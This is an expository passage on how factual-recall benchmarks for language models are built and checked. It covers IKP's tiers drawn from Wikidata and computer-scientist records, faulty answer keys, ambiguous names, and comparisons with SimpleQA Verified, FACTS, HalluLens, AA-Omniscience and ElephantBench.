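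The questions a model can write are therefore limited more tightly by what it outputs than by what it stores. Using more of the stored knowledge requires a supply of candidate answers. Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. This approach might suit founding years, because a program could list every year since 1800. However, Gekhman and colleagues didn't test dates, and the method needs access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5 or other closed models.

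Reasoning before answering is a more practical way to recover stored facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-viewed. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall 11–12% of the facts, though they had stored them. The benefit may be smaller for facts outside Wikipedia. On IKP's T6, GPT-5 scored 46% with reasoning and 44% in its standard setting, and Li found that across models the gains disappeared on T7.

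### Pooling several models

Different models know different facts, so several writers can cover more than one. Li's comparison of GPT-5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gives an idea of how much more. Of the T5 and T6 questions that at least one of them answered correctly, both answered 56%. Combining this with their scores gives the following rough breakdown of the 400 questions, ignoring half marks:

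| | Claude right | Claude not right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 right | 161 | 87 |
| GPT-5 not right | 41 | 111 |

GPT-5 alone could supply correct answer keys for about 248 of these questions, or 62%. The two models together could supply 289, or 72%. That gain is modest, and for the 128 facts that only one model gets right, a test-maker has to decide which model's answer to trust.

Agreement between models is much more informative. Among questions that two models both got wrong, Li counted how often their answers matched. Pairs of models from different companies matched about 2% of the time on average, and at least half of those pairs never matched. Because unrelated models rarely invent the same obscure fact, an answer they agree on is probably right.

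Models from different companies sometimes give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so on about eight of the 21 questions that both got wrong. They may have learned the same errors from similar training text, or some of the answer keys may be wrong. Versions of one model can't serve as independent checks on an answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, for example, shared 56% of their wrong answers.

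A test-maker who pools models therefore has to choose between coverage and reliability. Accepting answers from either model gives 289 usable facts mixed with an unknown number of errors, while requiring both models to agree gives a fairly accurate answer key but only 161 facts, fewer than GPT-5 answers correctly by itself.

### Hard for whom?

Each model has its own horizon, so a question beyond one model's horizon can be well within another's. Within the GPT-5 family, the nano version scores 5% on T5, the mini version 25% and the full model 80%. The full model could write questions from memory that the smaller ones mostly fail, but it could not find gaps in its own knowledge this way.

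A hypothetical world has 10,000 facts and three models. Small has learned 1,000 facts, Medium 3,000 and Large 6,000. In the first case, their knowledge is nested, so Medium has learned everything Small has, and Large has learned everything Medium has. Each model writes a test by choosing evenly among the facts it has learned. The table shows the average scores.

| Who writes the test | Small | Medium | Large |
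|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Large | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| Nobody (all 10,000 facts) | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Medium's test correctly measures Small's knowledge as a third of Medium's. But it gives Medium and Large the same perfect score, although Large has twice Medium's knowledge. Large's test ranks all three correctly but doesn't show that Large is missing 4,000 facts.

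Real models' knowledge only overlaps. Let Small and Medium share 800 facts, Small and Large 900, and Medium and Large 2,400.

| Who writes the test | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Medium | 27% | 100% | 80% |
| Large | 15% | 40% | 100% |
| Nobody (all 10,000 facts) | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Each model now scores highest on the test it wrote. Medium appears more knowledgeable than Large on Medium's test, and Small appears more knowledgeable than both on Small's. IKP's landmark models have a weaker form of this advantage on their own tiers.

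The breakdown for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shows the effect could be large. On all 400 questions, GPT-5 scores 62% and Claude about 50%. If Claude wrote a test from the 202 facts it knew, it would score 100% and GPT-5 about 80%, reversing their order. If GPT-5 wrote one from the 248 facts it knew, it would score 100% and Claude about 65%.

Partial overlap also means a weaker model can sometimes stump a stronger one. Claude knew roughly 41 facts that GPT-5 missed, a fifth of everything it knew in these tiers, but it couldn't have identified them without testing GPT-5.

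A model can learn something about its own gaps without an answer key. It could list museums, try several times to say when each one was founded, and count how often it declines or changes its answer. But this would miss wrong answers the model gives every time and museums it has never encountered. The method would probably overestimate the model's knowledge, especially of the rarest subjects.

### Giving the writer a search tool

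A model that can search doesn't have to know the answer to a question it writes, so its own knowledge no longer limits the answer key. Calderon and colleagues built their test this way. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts and write questions about them. The model then checked the questions using Google Search, and the software discarded a fact if any of its questions was unclear or had more than one answer. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts passed, and human reviewers removed fewer than 2% of those.

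This grounds the question in a corpus rather than extending the model's own knowledge, so the answer key is as good as the source and the model's reading of it. Calderon and colleagues sampled the pages themselves, but a model that decides what to search for may well return to familiar subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge. To get obscure questions reliably, a test-maker has to take both the subject and the answer from outside the model.

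## How are questions built from outside records?

Li took the subjects and answers of IKP's harder questions from records that people maintain. Most questions in T3 and T4, and all in T5 to T7, come from Wikidata or from the bibliographies DBLP, which covers computer science, and OpenAlex, which covers all fields. The facts in PopQA and Head-to-Tail also come from databases.

### From a database entry to a question

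A Wikidata entry consists of named fields. The entry for a river, for example, can give its country, its region and the body of water it flows into. Every entry uses the same set of fields, so a program can request all the rivers whose river-mouth field is filled in.

The T7 question "Into what body of water does the Bolshaya Khopa in Arkhangelsk Oblast, Russia flow?" shows how an entry becomes a question:

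1. Choose a record and a kind of subject. Here the record is Wikidata and the subjects are rivers.
2. Sample subjects from several bands of popularity, so that the candidates range from well known to obscure. The Bolshaya Khopa belongs at the obscure end.
3. Read the answer from a named field. The river-mouth field gives the Soyana.
4. Add an identifying detail from a different field. The region, Arkhangelsk Oblast, separates this river from any others with the same name.
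5. Look up the answer in a second source, such as Wikipedia.
6. Put the question to the six landmark models. All six missed this one, so it went into T7.

If entries were sampled at random, nearly all the candidates would be obscure, just as almost all of IMDb's films were obscure in Head-to-Tail. Li instead divided the entries into quarters by the monthly views of their Wikipedia pages and sampled from each quarter. Elsewhere in the paper he says he used sitelinks, so it isn't clear which count he relied on. The bands only have to be roughly right, because the landmarks determine the final tier.

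The choice of field affects how easily a model can guess the answer. A river can flow into any of thousands of rivers, lakes and seas, and a model that knows only the region would probably name a bigger river than the Soyana. Answers are much easier to guess when the question asks for a country, as the one about Tadekho Hill does.

The identifying detail has to narrow down the subject without giving away the answer. One IKP question asks who painted "The Virgin of Carmel" and gives the year, 1522, because many religious paintings share a title. Li says that every Wikidata question that names an entity includes such a detail, but some of his examples don't. For instance, the T6 question about when the Museu da Misericórdia was founded gives neither a city nor a country.

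He originally used only founding years for the Wikidata questions in T6 and T7. A model that was bad at recalling dates would have done badly on all of them, even if it could answer plenty of other obscure questions. After an audit, he replaced some of them so that the set covered 16 types of fact, including film directors, sculptors and river mouths. The Bolshaya Khopa question must have been one of the replacements.

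For the replacements, he reversed the last two steps, putting the questions to the landmarks before looking up the answers. Software can put hundreds of questions to the landmarks easily, but looking up answers takes a person time, so it makes sense to do that only for questions in a tier that needs them. In one round he drew 250 candidates from Wikidata. The landmarks gave a consistent pattern on 228 of them, 29 of which fell in T7, and 21 of those passed the check against the web. That round took about 12 candidates for each usable T7 question, while a later one, limited to the types of fact that had proved most reliable, took only about four.

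If the second source changes the answer, the question has to be graded against the landmark models again, because the new answer changes which of them count as right. Li says he checked all 341 Wikidata questions in T5 to T7 against other sources, but he reports only about 120 manual checks, so it's unclear how he checked the rest.

### Questions about computer scientists

The other 345 questions from records are each about a computer scientist. Li sampled the names from DBLP and OpenAlex by citation count, aiming for people with 10 to 50 citations in T7, 50 to 500 in T6 and 500 to 5,000 in T5. Many questions then changed tier based on the landmark models. Only 36 of the 345 researchers have fewer than 100 citations, but T7 contains 100 researchers, so at least 64 of those have 100 or more citations, above the planned maximum of 50. The landmark models did worse on well-cited computer scientists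 than Li's citation ranges had predicted.

He left out researchers whose main field is machine learning, because models seem to know them unusually well. In a comparison of 20 people, every machine-learning researcher had a recognition rate of at least 43%, including some with fewer than 300 citations.

DBLP doesn't list each person's subfield, so he inferred it from where they publish. Papers at SIGCOMM, a networking conference, point to computer networking, and papers at CRYPTO point to computer security. He looked at each person's five most-cited papers and dropped anyone whose papers spanned three or more unrelated subfields.

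Asking only for the subfield would have been too easy, because there are few plausible answers. Computer security is the subfield of 62 of the 345 researchers, so a model that had never encountered any of them could get 18% of the questions right by always answering "computer security."

The question therefore also asks for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with the person, and invites the model to say so if it doesn't know who the person is. Li gives the example of Dan Schatzberg, whom OpenAlex lists under computer architecture. A model could guess that subfield, but it is much less likely to guess that he worked on the systems TMO and EbbRT or has been at Boston University and Meta.

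To check such details, he stored a record for each researcher, mostly from OpenAlex. It contains:

- a main subfield and up to three others that also count as correct
- one or two institutions
- names of systems, which a program extracted from the titles of the ten most-cited papers
- five or six conferences or journals
- the five most frequent co-authors
- the five most-cited papers.

A second model compares each response with this record. The right subfield with a matching detail earns a full mark, and the right subfield alone earns half. The model that always answers "computer security" would therefore earn about 9% of the marks instead of 18%.

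Guessing can still work because the judge also accepts a conference or journal from the stored record, even though the question doesn't ask for one. Most security researchers publish at the same few conferences, so a model could guess the subfield, add a leading conference, and sometimes get full marks for a person it had never encountered. Probably few models do this, but removing conferences from the list of accepted details would prevent it.

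### Where the 1,400 questions come from

The table shows the source of the questions in each tier. The last column covers questions that Li wrote himself or carried over from earlier versions.

| Tier | GPT-5 | Wikidata | Computer scientists | Manual and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 166 | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| T2 | 152 | 5 | 0 | 43 |
| T3 | 51 | 94 | 35 | 20 |
| T4 | 32 | 111 | 51 | 6 |
| T5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
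| T6 | 0 | 141 | 59 | 0 |
| T7 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 401 | 557 | 345 | 97 |

GPT-5 wrote none of the questions in T5 to T7, so the answer keys don't contain its mistakes, and it doesn't get the advantage of answering its own questions.

The tiers differ in subject as well as obscurity. T1 and T2 have no questions about computer scientists, while half the questions in T5 and T7 are about them. A model that had learned a lot about computer science and little else would therefore seem better at obscure facts in general than it was. A fairer comparison would use the same mix of subjects in every tier, for example famous, middling and obscure rivers. This would be hard to do for computer scientists, because even the best known are obscure to a very small model.

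### What makes an answer independently verifiable

Li prefers these records because people can verify the answers without relying on a language model. For that to work, the answer must come from a source other than a model, readers must be able to open that source, and only one answer can be defensible.

The river question meets all of these conditions. The answer comes from a Wikidata entry that anyone can open, and a river normally has one mouth.

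The question about the Battle of Hastings is less straightforward because its answer came from GPT-5. We can trust the answer because any encyclopedia confirms it. Someone can independently verify a model's answer by finding a source for it, which is easy for a famous battle but much harder for an obscure fact.

To check the questions in the closed-book part of Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose an answer to each one using a search tool. They kept a question only if the search results included a Wikipedia page that supported the answer. Three people then checked each answer against the web, not just the page Gemini had found. These checkers also had to identify a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer, and the question was dropped if they couldn't.

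A link doesn't guarantee that an answer is well supported. Every question in the original SimpleQA has at least two links, supplied by different people, but Haas and colleagues found that some were dead or irrelevant, including one that led to an NFT (a kind of digital collectible). Two working links are also weaker evidence than they seem if one site copied the other. Editors often copy facts between Wikipedia and Wikidata, so a university's own website is better confirmation of its Wikidata entry than Wikipedia is.

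Questions that ask for a number often have more than one defensible answer. SimpleQA asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the answer in its key is 8,282. A model that answered 8,333 was marked wrong, although it was off by less than 1%. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to such answers. They sorted about 200 numerical answers by how exact a response should be. Small counts and fixed values, 44% of the total, still require an exact match. Another 42% allow a margin of about 1%, and 6% allow about 5%. They excluded the remaining 8% because the answer was an identifier, such as a code, or an obvious error.

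Research subfields have a similar problem, since someone who designs distributed databases could reasonably belong to two. The additional subfields in IKP's stored records serve much the same purpose as the ranges in SimpleQA Verified.

Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), the project's public code repository, contains all 1,400 questions and a separate file without the 89 doubtful ones. Because the questions are public, readers can check the answers, and Sturb and LawrenceC found problems in the April version this way. But the answers may also end up in the training text of future models, and Li himself writes that the questions should stay private for this reason. He suggests using the same procedure to generate a new set about different subjects, which he says takes a few hours of computing, though checking the new answers by hand would take longer.

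Other test-makers publish only some of their questions. The closed-book FACTS test has 2,104 questions, half of them private. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, also has a public and a private part. If models had memorised the public answers, they would score higher on the public part. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign of memorisation yet.

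### Jobs that a model can still do

A model can still word the questions, as long as the answer comes from the record. IKP uses a program to fill in templates, but templates work only for facts that fit into a database field. For facts stated in ordinary prose, a person or a model has to read the passage, as in AutoBencher.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, built each question from one section of a Wikipedia article. A model wrote a question about the section, then separately answered it using only that section. If it couldn't, the software prompted the model for a new question. The software also discarded questions whose answers were longer than ten words. Separating the steps helps because a model that writes a question and answer together may not notice that the question leaves out something a reader needs to know. When Bang and colleagues checked a sample, 97.2% of the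 answers were correct.

Models can also spot unclear questions. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated agent to write, filter and revise questions, and people reviewed the results. One draft asked, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case from 2020. The added detail serves the same purpose as "Arkhangelsk Oblast" in the river question. The agent also deleted a question about when the documentation for version 3.13 of the programming language Python was last modified, because it tested knowledge of one web page rather than of Python.

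Language models are also suited to marking, because a judge with the answer key only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing. It can do this even if the Soyana never appeared in its training data. Judges still make mistakes. Bang and colleagues found that their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, marked 95.6% of answers correctly, compared with more than 99% for Li's judge, the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The questions and checking methods differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that judges have improved.

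To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had a judge mark the same responses ten times at a high temperature, then read the responses whose marks varied most. Some responses listed several possible answers without choosing one. The revised instructions count these as not attempted, so a model can't gain by listing every likely candidate.

A judge might also favour models from its own company. Cheng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the FACTS answers, and Google's models came first and second. The ranking stayed the same when they used a panel that added judges from OpenAI and xAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first on SimpleQA Verified, where the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so bias in the judge probably doesn't explain Google's lead.

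### How other tests choose their subjects

IKP samples its subjects by popularity, whereas SimpleQA's question writers could choose their own, and some evidently reused a formula that worked. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, 2.7% of the set. The set also included groups of similar questions about Indian vehicle registration codes and episodes of *South Park*. Human writers therefore have favourite subjects too, although theirs are more obscure than a model's.

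To make SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000. They allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and balanced the topics and answer types. They also removed 809 questions whose sources included sites that restrict how AI can use their pages. Many obscure facts appear on only a few sites, so some models might never have been trained on the answers to those questions.

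They didn't measure rarity, but when they had to choose between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. This seems to have distorted the results. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher. In IKP, the distortion is in the opposite direction, and landmarks have an advantage on their own tiers.

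The FACTS questions start from what users want to know. Cheng and colleagues filtered them using only open models, to avoid disadvantaging any of the closed models they planned to test. The resulting questions include who played harmonica on the theme of the American television series *The Rockford Files* and what the boiling point of triphosgene is. They are obscure, but the set doesn't show how obscure each one is.

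AA-Omniscience covers 42 professional topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues chose these areas for their economic importance and took facts from official documents and other well-regarded sources. They controlled difficulty by testing the questions on models from many companies, but did not measure how often each fact appears in text. A question about contract law may be hard because few texts give the answer or because the texts that do are recent. Recency probably matters little, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts first published in 2025.

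The Wikipedia questions in HalluLens are the closest to IKP's in design. Bang and colleagues divided 44,754 well-written articles into ten bands by harmonic centrality and drew 500 from each band, for 5,000 questions. Harmonic centrality measures how easily a reader can reach an article by following links. Each other page contributes 1 divided by the number of clicks it takes to get from that page to the article. An article that 100 pages link to directly, and that another 1,000 pages reach in two clicks, gets 100 + 500 = 600 from those pages.

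This controls how prominent the article is, but not how rare the fact is. One question asks where the film *Honeyland* ranked in an IndieWire survey of more than 300 critics, a fact far less widely known than the film. The bands also leave out the most obscure subjects, such as a small river with a two-sentence article, because someone has to care about a subject to write a good article about it.

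HalluLens writes new questions for each evaluation, so models can't memorise the answers beforehand as they could with a fixed set. Scores varied little between three sets of questions, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point. But results from different studies are harder to compare. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) used the same method to test diffusion language models, which refine a whole stretch of text instead of writing it one word at a time. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the original Llama models to write the questions and mark the answers, so any difference from the original scores could come from the questions or the judge.

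### How models score

The table compares the share of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly with the highest score in each test's published results. For IKP, the table leaves out the Gemini 3 family because one of those models is a landmark. The second row averages the scores for the three tiers that come entirely from records.

| Test | GPT-5 | Highest score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
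| IKP, all tiers | 76% | 83% | GPT-5.5 Pro, July 2026 |
| IKP, T5 to T7 | 47% | 63% | GPT-5.5 Pro, July 2026 |
| FACTS, closed-book | 56% | 76% | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 51% | 55% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, September 2025 |
| HalluLens, Wikipedia questions | – | 53% | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| AA-Omniscience | 39% | 68% | Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1, autumn 2026 |

GPT-5's scores range from 39% to 76%, mostly because the tests differ in difficulty. Its overall IKP score is high because it gets nearly everything right in T1 to T3. On T5 to T7 alone, it scores about as well as on FACTS and SimpleQA Verified. Instructions also affect scores. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction to answer only if confident, which lowers the number of correct answers from a model that follows it.

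The results for FACTS, SimpleQA Verified and HalluLens are at least a year old, so today's models would probably do better. When Wei and colleagues released the original SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o and Claude both scored under 50%. On the FACTS questions, Google's best score rose from 63% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with Gemini 3 Pro. Search makes a far bigger difference. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools answer almost all of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. This is also good evidence that the answer key matches what people can find online.

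AA-Omniscience has the most recent scores. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%. Artificial Analysis later reported 57% for GPT-5.5. The October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.1 still reached 68% on it. The improvement since 2025 is therefore larger than the 29-point difference in scores.

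The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Refusals and partly correct answers count as zero. In 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis now lists scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The leading models in these figures behave differently when they don't know something. Claude Fable 5.1 is right on 68% of the questions and has a net score of 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% and decline or partly answer only the other 10%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% of the responses that aren't fully correct are wrong. Given its net score of 54, it is right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%, and it declines or partly answers the other 37%. Some of Claude Fable 5.1's lead in accuracy may come from lucky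 guesses on questions that Gemini 4 Carbon would have declined.

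## What goes wrong with questions built from records?

Wikidata lists Los Gatos, California, as the headquarters of Roku, which makes TV streaming devices. Roku moved to San Jose in 2019. If a program turns that entry into a question, the answer key will be wrong, and the judge will mark down any model that correctly answers San Jose.

Taking answers from records avoids relying on a model's memory, but records also contain mistakes. Sorting the questions by difficulty then puts most of the wrong answers in the hardest tier, where few people know enough to notice them.

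### Faults in Wikidata

Li came across the Roku entry when he audited IKP's Wikidata questions in T5 to T7. He corrected four answers, reworded 64 questions to add an identifying detail, and replaced 51, for a total of 119 changes. The table gives an example of each kind of fault he found.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale or wrong value | The founding year of Makran Medical College is 2015 in Wikidata but 2017 in Wikipedia | Correct the answer |
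| Wrong date extracted | Li's software recorded 1905 for the George Eastman Museum, although Wikidata has 1947 | Correct the answer |
| Ambiguous name | "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida | Add a detail to the question |
| Contested place | Wikidata puts Loaita Cay in Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it | Drop the question |
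| Several valid answers | The Cinémathèque de Tanger in Morocco has three founders | Have the judge accept any of them |

Ambiguous names were the most common fault, affecting about 12% of the Wikidata questions in these tiers. They do the most damage when an obscure subject shares its name with a famous one. Asked when Norwich was founded, a model will probably answer for the English city, but the question was built from the entry for a town in Vermont. The answer is marked wrong, which makes a vaguely worded question look like one about an obscure place.

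Some values are wrong because of how people fill in a field. For sculptures, Wikidata's creator field often names the foundry that cast the bronze. For Alberto Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I*, it listed the foundry Susse Frères. The screenwriter field can likewise name the author of the original story. For the Japanese film *Twenty-Four Eyes*, it listed the novelist Sakae Tsuboi instead of Keisuke Kinoshita, who wrote the screenplay.

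### How reliable each kind of fact is

While looking for replacement questions, Li compared Wikidata's answers with Wikipedia and other web sources. The share that passed this check depended heavily on what the question asked for.

| Answer | Passed the web check |
|---|---|
| Body of water a river flows into | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% |
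| Film director | 67–100% |
| Founder | 75% |
| Sculptor | about 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

The top and bottom of the table make sense, because a river keeps the same mouth for centuries, while a company can move and its entry may still list the old address. About 70% of the attributions of paintings were right, but nearly all of the obscure paintings had titles that many other works share, such as "Madonna and Child", so Li considers questions about painters essentially unusable in T7.

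The percentages are based on only 93 candidates, which Li checked over four rounds, an average of about nine for each type of fact. If 75% of the entries for some type were right, a sample of nine would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. River mouths are almost certainly more reliable than headquarters, but the order in the middle of the table could easily change with more checks.

Li checked only candidates that were already in T6 or T7, where the landmark test tends to put wrong entries, so the figures also don't mean that three quarters of Wikidata's headquarters entries are wrong.

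### Why wrong answers collect in the top tier

A question enters T7 if all six landmark models get it wrong. Some questions qualify because the fact is extremely obscure, but a question can also qualify because its answer key is wrong. In that case, correct answers are marked wrong, and incorrect answers are unlikely to match the particular error in the key.

Suppose a test-maker has 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. Of the other 950, 100 are questions that no landmark answers correctly. If no landmark gives any of the 50 wrong answers in the keys either, those 50 questions also land in the top tier, which then has 150 questions, a third of them faulty. The error rate is only 5% among all the candidates and zero in the lower tiers. A model that gave the true answer to every question would score 67% on the top tier.

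The share of faulty questions in a tier depends on how many sound questions are left in it and how many wrong answer keys the test-maker has already found.

| Situation | Sound questions in top tier | Wrong keys in top tier | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| A stronger landmark answers 60 of the sound ones | 40 | 50 | 56% |
| Checks remove 40 of the wrong keys beforehand | 100 | 10 | 9% |

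The second row means the top tier gets worse as models improve, because a better landmark moves sound questions out of it and leaves the faulty ones.

Some questions with wrong keys will not be placed in the top tier. If a landmark has learned the same mistake from Wikidata, its answer will match the key, and the question will go into a lower tier or fail the monotonicity filter.

IKP provides good evidence that this selection happens. After Li corrected the answers to five T7 questions, he put them through the landmark test again, and all five moved to T5. Kimi K2.5, the landmark for T5, must therefore have known the right answers. (Elsewhere he counts four corrections, so one of the two numbers is probably a slip.)

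The questions about computer scientists had a similar problem. Li found 16 names that belonged to no real computer scientist. OpenAlex had mixed them up with people in other fields, such as a chemist, a virologist and a radiologist. All 16 were in T7, which has 100 questions about researchers. A model that said it knew of no such computer scientist would have been right but received no points. Li replaced all 16.

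The replacement rounds give a rough idea of how common faults are among the hardest candidates. Li checked 57 T7 candidates in two rounds that covered 11 or 12 types of fact each, and 18 of them (32%) failed. This is close to the third in the example only by coincidence, because his failures also include ambiguous and contested questions.

A test-maker with limited time should therefore check the top tier first. In the example, the 150 questions in that tier include all 50 wrong keys, while a random 150 of the 1,000 candidates would include seven or eight. If several unrelated models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is probably wrong or the question ambiguous, so that question is also worth checking.

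### Two counts of shared names

Sturb and LawrenceC found many ambiguous questions in the April version of IKP, even though it had already been through the Wikidata audit. One was about which country Cape Simpson is in. The answer key listed Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons.

They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions. Li later ran his own automated check, which flagged 89. Both were mainly checks for shared names, but they used different rules.

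| | Sturb and LawrenceC | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for researchers | At least two people with the name have 50 or more citations each | Someone else with the exact name, at a different institution, has 100 or more citations |
| Researcher questions flagged | 86 (24.9%) | 59 (17.1%) |
| Rule for Wikidata subjects | At least three entries share the name | At least two entries of the same type share the name, and the question adds no identifying detail |
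| Wikidata questions flagged | 45 (8.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |

Li's total includes one handwritten question with a wrong answer. Sturb and LawrenceC found two such questions but left them out of their total of 131, which would otherwise be 133. One of the two asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh. The answer key gave Keokradong, but newer surveys point to Saka Haphong.

For researchers, Li's rule counts fewer namesakes as a problem, since it ignores those with fewer than 100 citations. For Wikidata, the two rules can flag different questions. Sturb and LawrenceC's rule would flag a river that shares its name with a film and a village, although nobody would confuse the three if the question asked where the river flows. Their rule would not flag two rivers with the same name, because it requires three entries, but Li's rule would unless the question gave a detail such as the region.

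Neither count shows how many questions misled a model. OpenAlex sometimes splits one person's work among several profiles, so a rule based on profiles can count one researcher as two. Sturb and LawrenceC give the example of Stjepan Picek, a name with 17 profiles, two of them well cited. The name is unusual enough that many of these profiles may belong to the same person.

Searching for shared names misses other kinds of ambiguity. IKP lists 1890 as the founding year of the nursing school at the University of Texas at Austin, but that school began in Galveston. The university first offered nursing courses in Austin in 1960, and the school became part of the university in 1976. Models often answer 1960 or 1976.

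Another example is Li's finding that only 18% of models recognised Dan Suciu, a researcher with about 24,000 citations, which seemed to show that citations don't guarantee recognition. But the answer key gives his field as programming languages, while his most-cited and most recent work is on databases. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that a model answering "databases" is marked wrong. His low recognition rate may therefore be due more to the key than to what models know.

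Shared names don't become more common as the tiers get harder. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 31% of the researcher questions in T3, 22% in T4, 25% in T5, 24% in T6 and 25% in T7. Li reports that his 89 cases are mostly in T3 to T7, but so are nearly all the questions from records. The evidence that errors are more common in the hardest tiers is therefore much stronger for wrong keys than for shared names.

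When Li removed the 89 questions and recalculated, his size estimates for individual leading models changed by less than 5%. The fit between size and score improved slightly. (Sturb and LawrenceC's much lower size estimates also reflect a change in scoring, so they don't isolate the effect of bad questions.)

It makes sense that the estimates barely moved, because removing questions that most models fail raises nearly every model's score, and Li then refits the line that relates scores to size, which cancels out any change the models share. The result shows that these 89 questions had little effect on the size estimates, but not how many of the other 1,311 have wrong answers. A bad question can still mislead anyone who wants to know about one person or fact, as with Suciu.

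### Rare facts with several accounts

Giving each question a single correct answer assumes that reliable sources agree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know when reliable sources disagree. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, released in August 2026, has 1,094 questions, each with two documented answers. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

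They looked for disagreements in web pages that a quality filter had rejected, reasoning that models see such pages less often in training. The method has five steps:

1. A language model labels each page by topic. The software pairs pages that share a topic or mention the same person, place or event.
2. The model reads both pages in a pair and decides whether they agree about a fact, contradict each other or discuss different things.
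3. For each of 4,127 contradictions, another model writes one question that names the subject and one that only describes it.
4. A model with a search tool looks for independent support for both answers.
5. People review the questions and the evidence.

Only 13% of the 8,254 candidate questions remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. The final questions cover about 400 separate disagreements, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

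The models had to answer closed-book, with instructions to give every value they remembered if sources disagreed and to say so if they didn't know. The table shows results for five of the 32 models. "Neither" includes responses that gave a correct account along with a wrong one.

| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
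| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

No model did better than Kimi K3. On 206 questions (18.8%), none of the 32 models gave both accounts.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in their web collection supported each account. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, the share of complete answers, which give both accounts, was 15 points higher. The same increase for the more common account went with 10 points fewer failures but 4 points fewer complete answers. These are correlations, and the collection may differ from any model's training data. They fit the idea that a model learns each account from the texts that state it, so training on many mentions of one date doesn't help it learn the other.

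The facts are often less rare than the method suggests, and in many cases only the second account is rare. A poor-quality page can repeat a widely covered fact, and the questions include Frederick Douglass's year of birth and the date of Marilyn Monroe's death. The best models fail completely on only 2–3% of the questions.

Some of the second accounts are also doubtful. Early reports said that 78 members of New Zealand's parliament had voted for the first reading of a marriage bill in 2012, but the corrected count was 80. A model that answers 80 gets credit for only one account. Another question is when the game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded* came out in Europe. One source gives 14 January 2011 for Europe, while the other gives 11 January for "the west", which may refer to North America. None of the 32 models gave both answers to either question. The 52% therefore probably understates the share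 of genuine disagreements for which the best model can give both accounts.

These results matter for tests that accept only one answer. If the answer key contains the less common account, a model that knows only the common one will be marked wrong, and the question will look harder than it is. On a set like SimpleQA, a model that knows both accounts may do no better, because giving two answers without choosing between them gets no credit. A test-maker can avoid this by recording every documented answer, as Li did for places with several founders, or by asking what a particular source reports.

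### What the records leave out

Even a perfectly accurate record covers only some kinds of fact. IKP's T5 to T7 contain 600 questions, of which 259 (43%) are about computer scientists and the other 341 come from Wikidata. Sturb and LawrenceC criticised this lack of variety in the hard questions.

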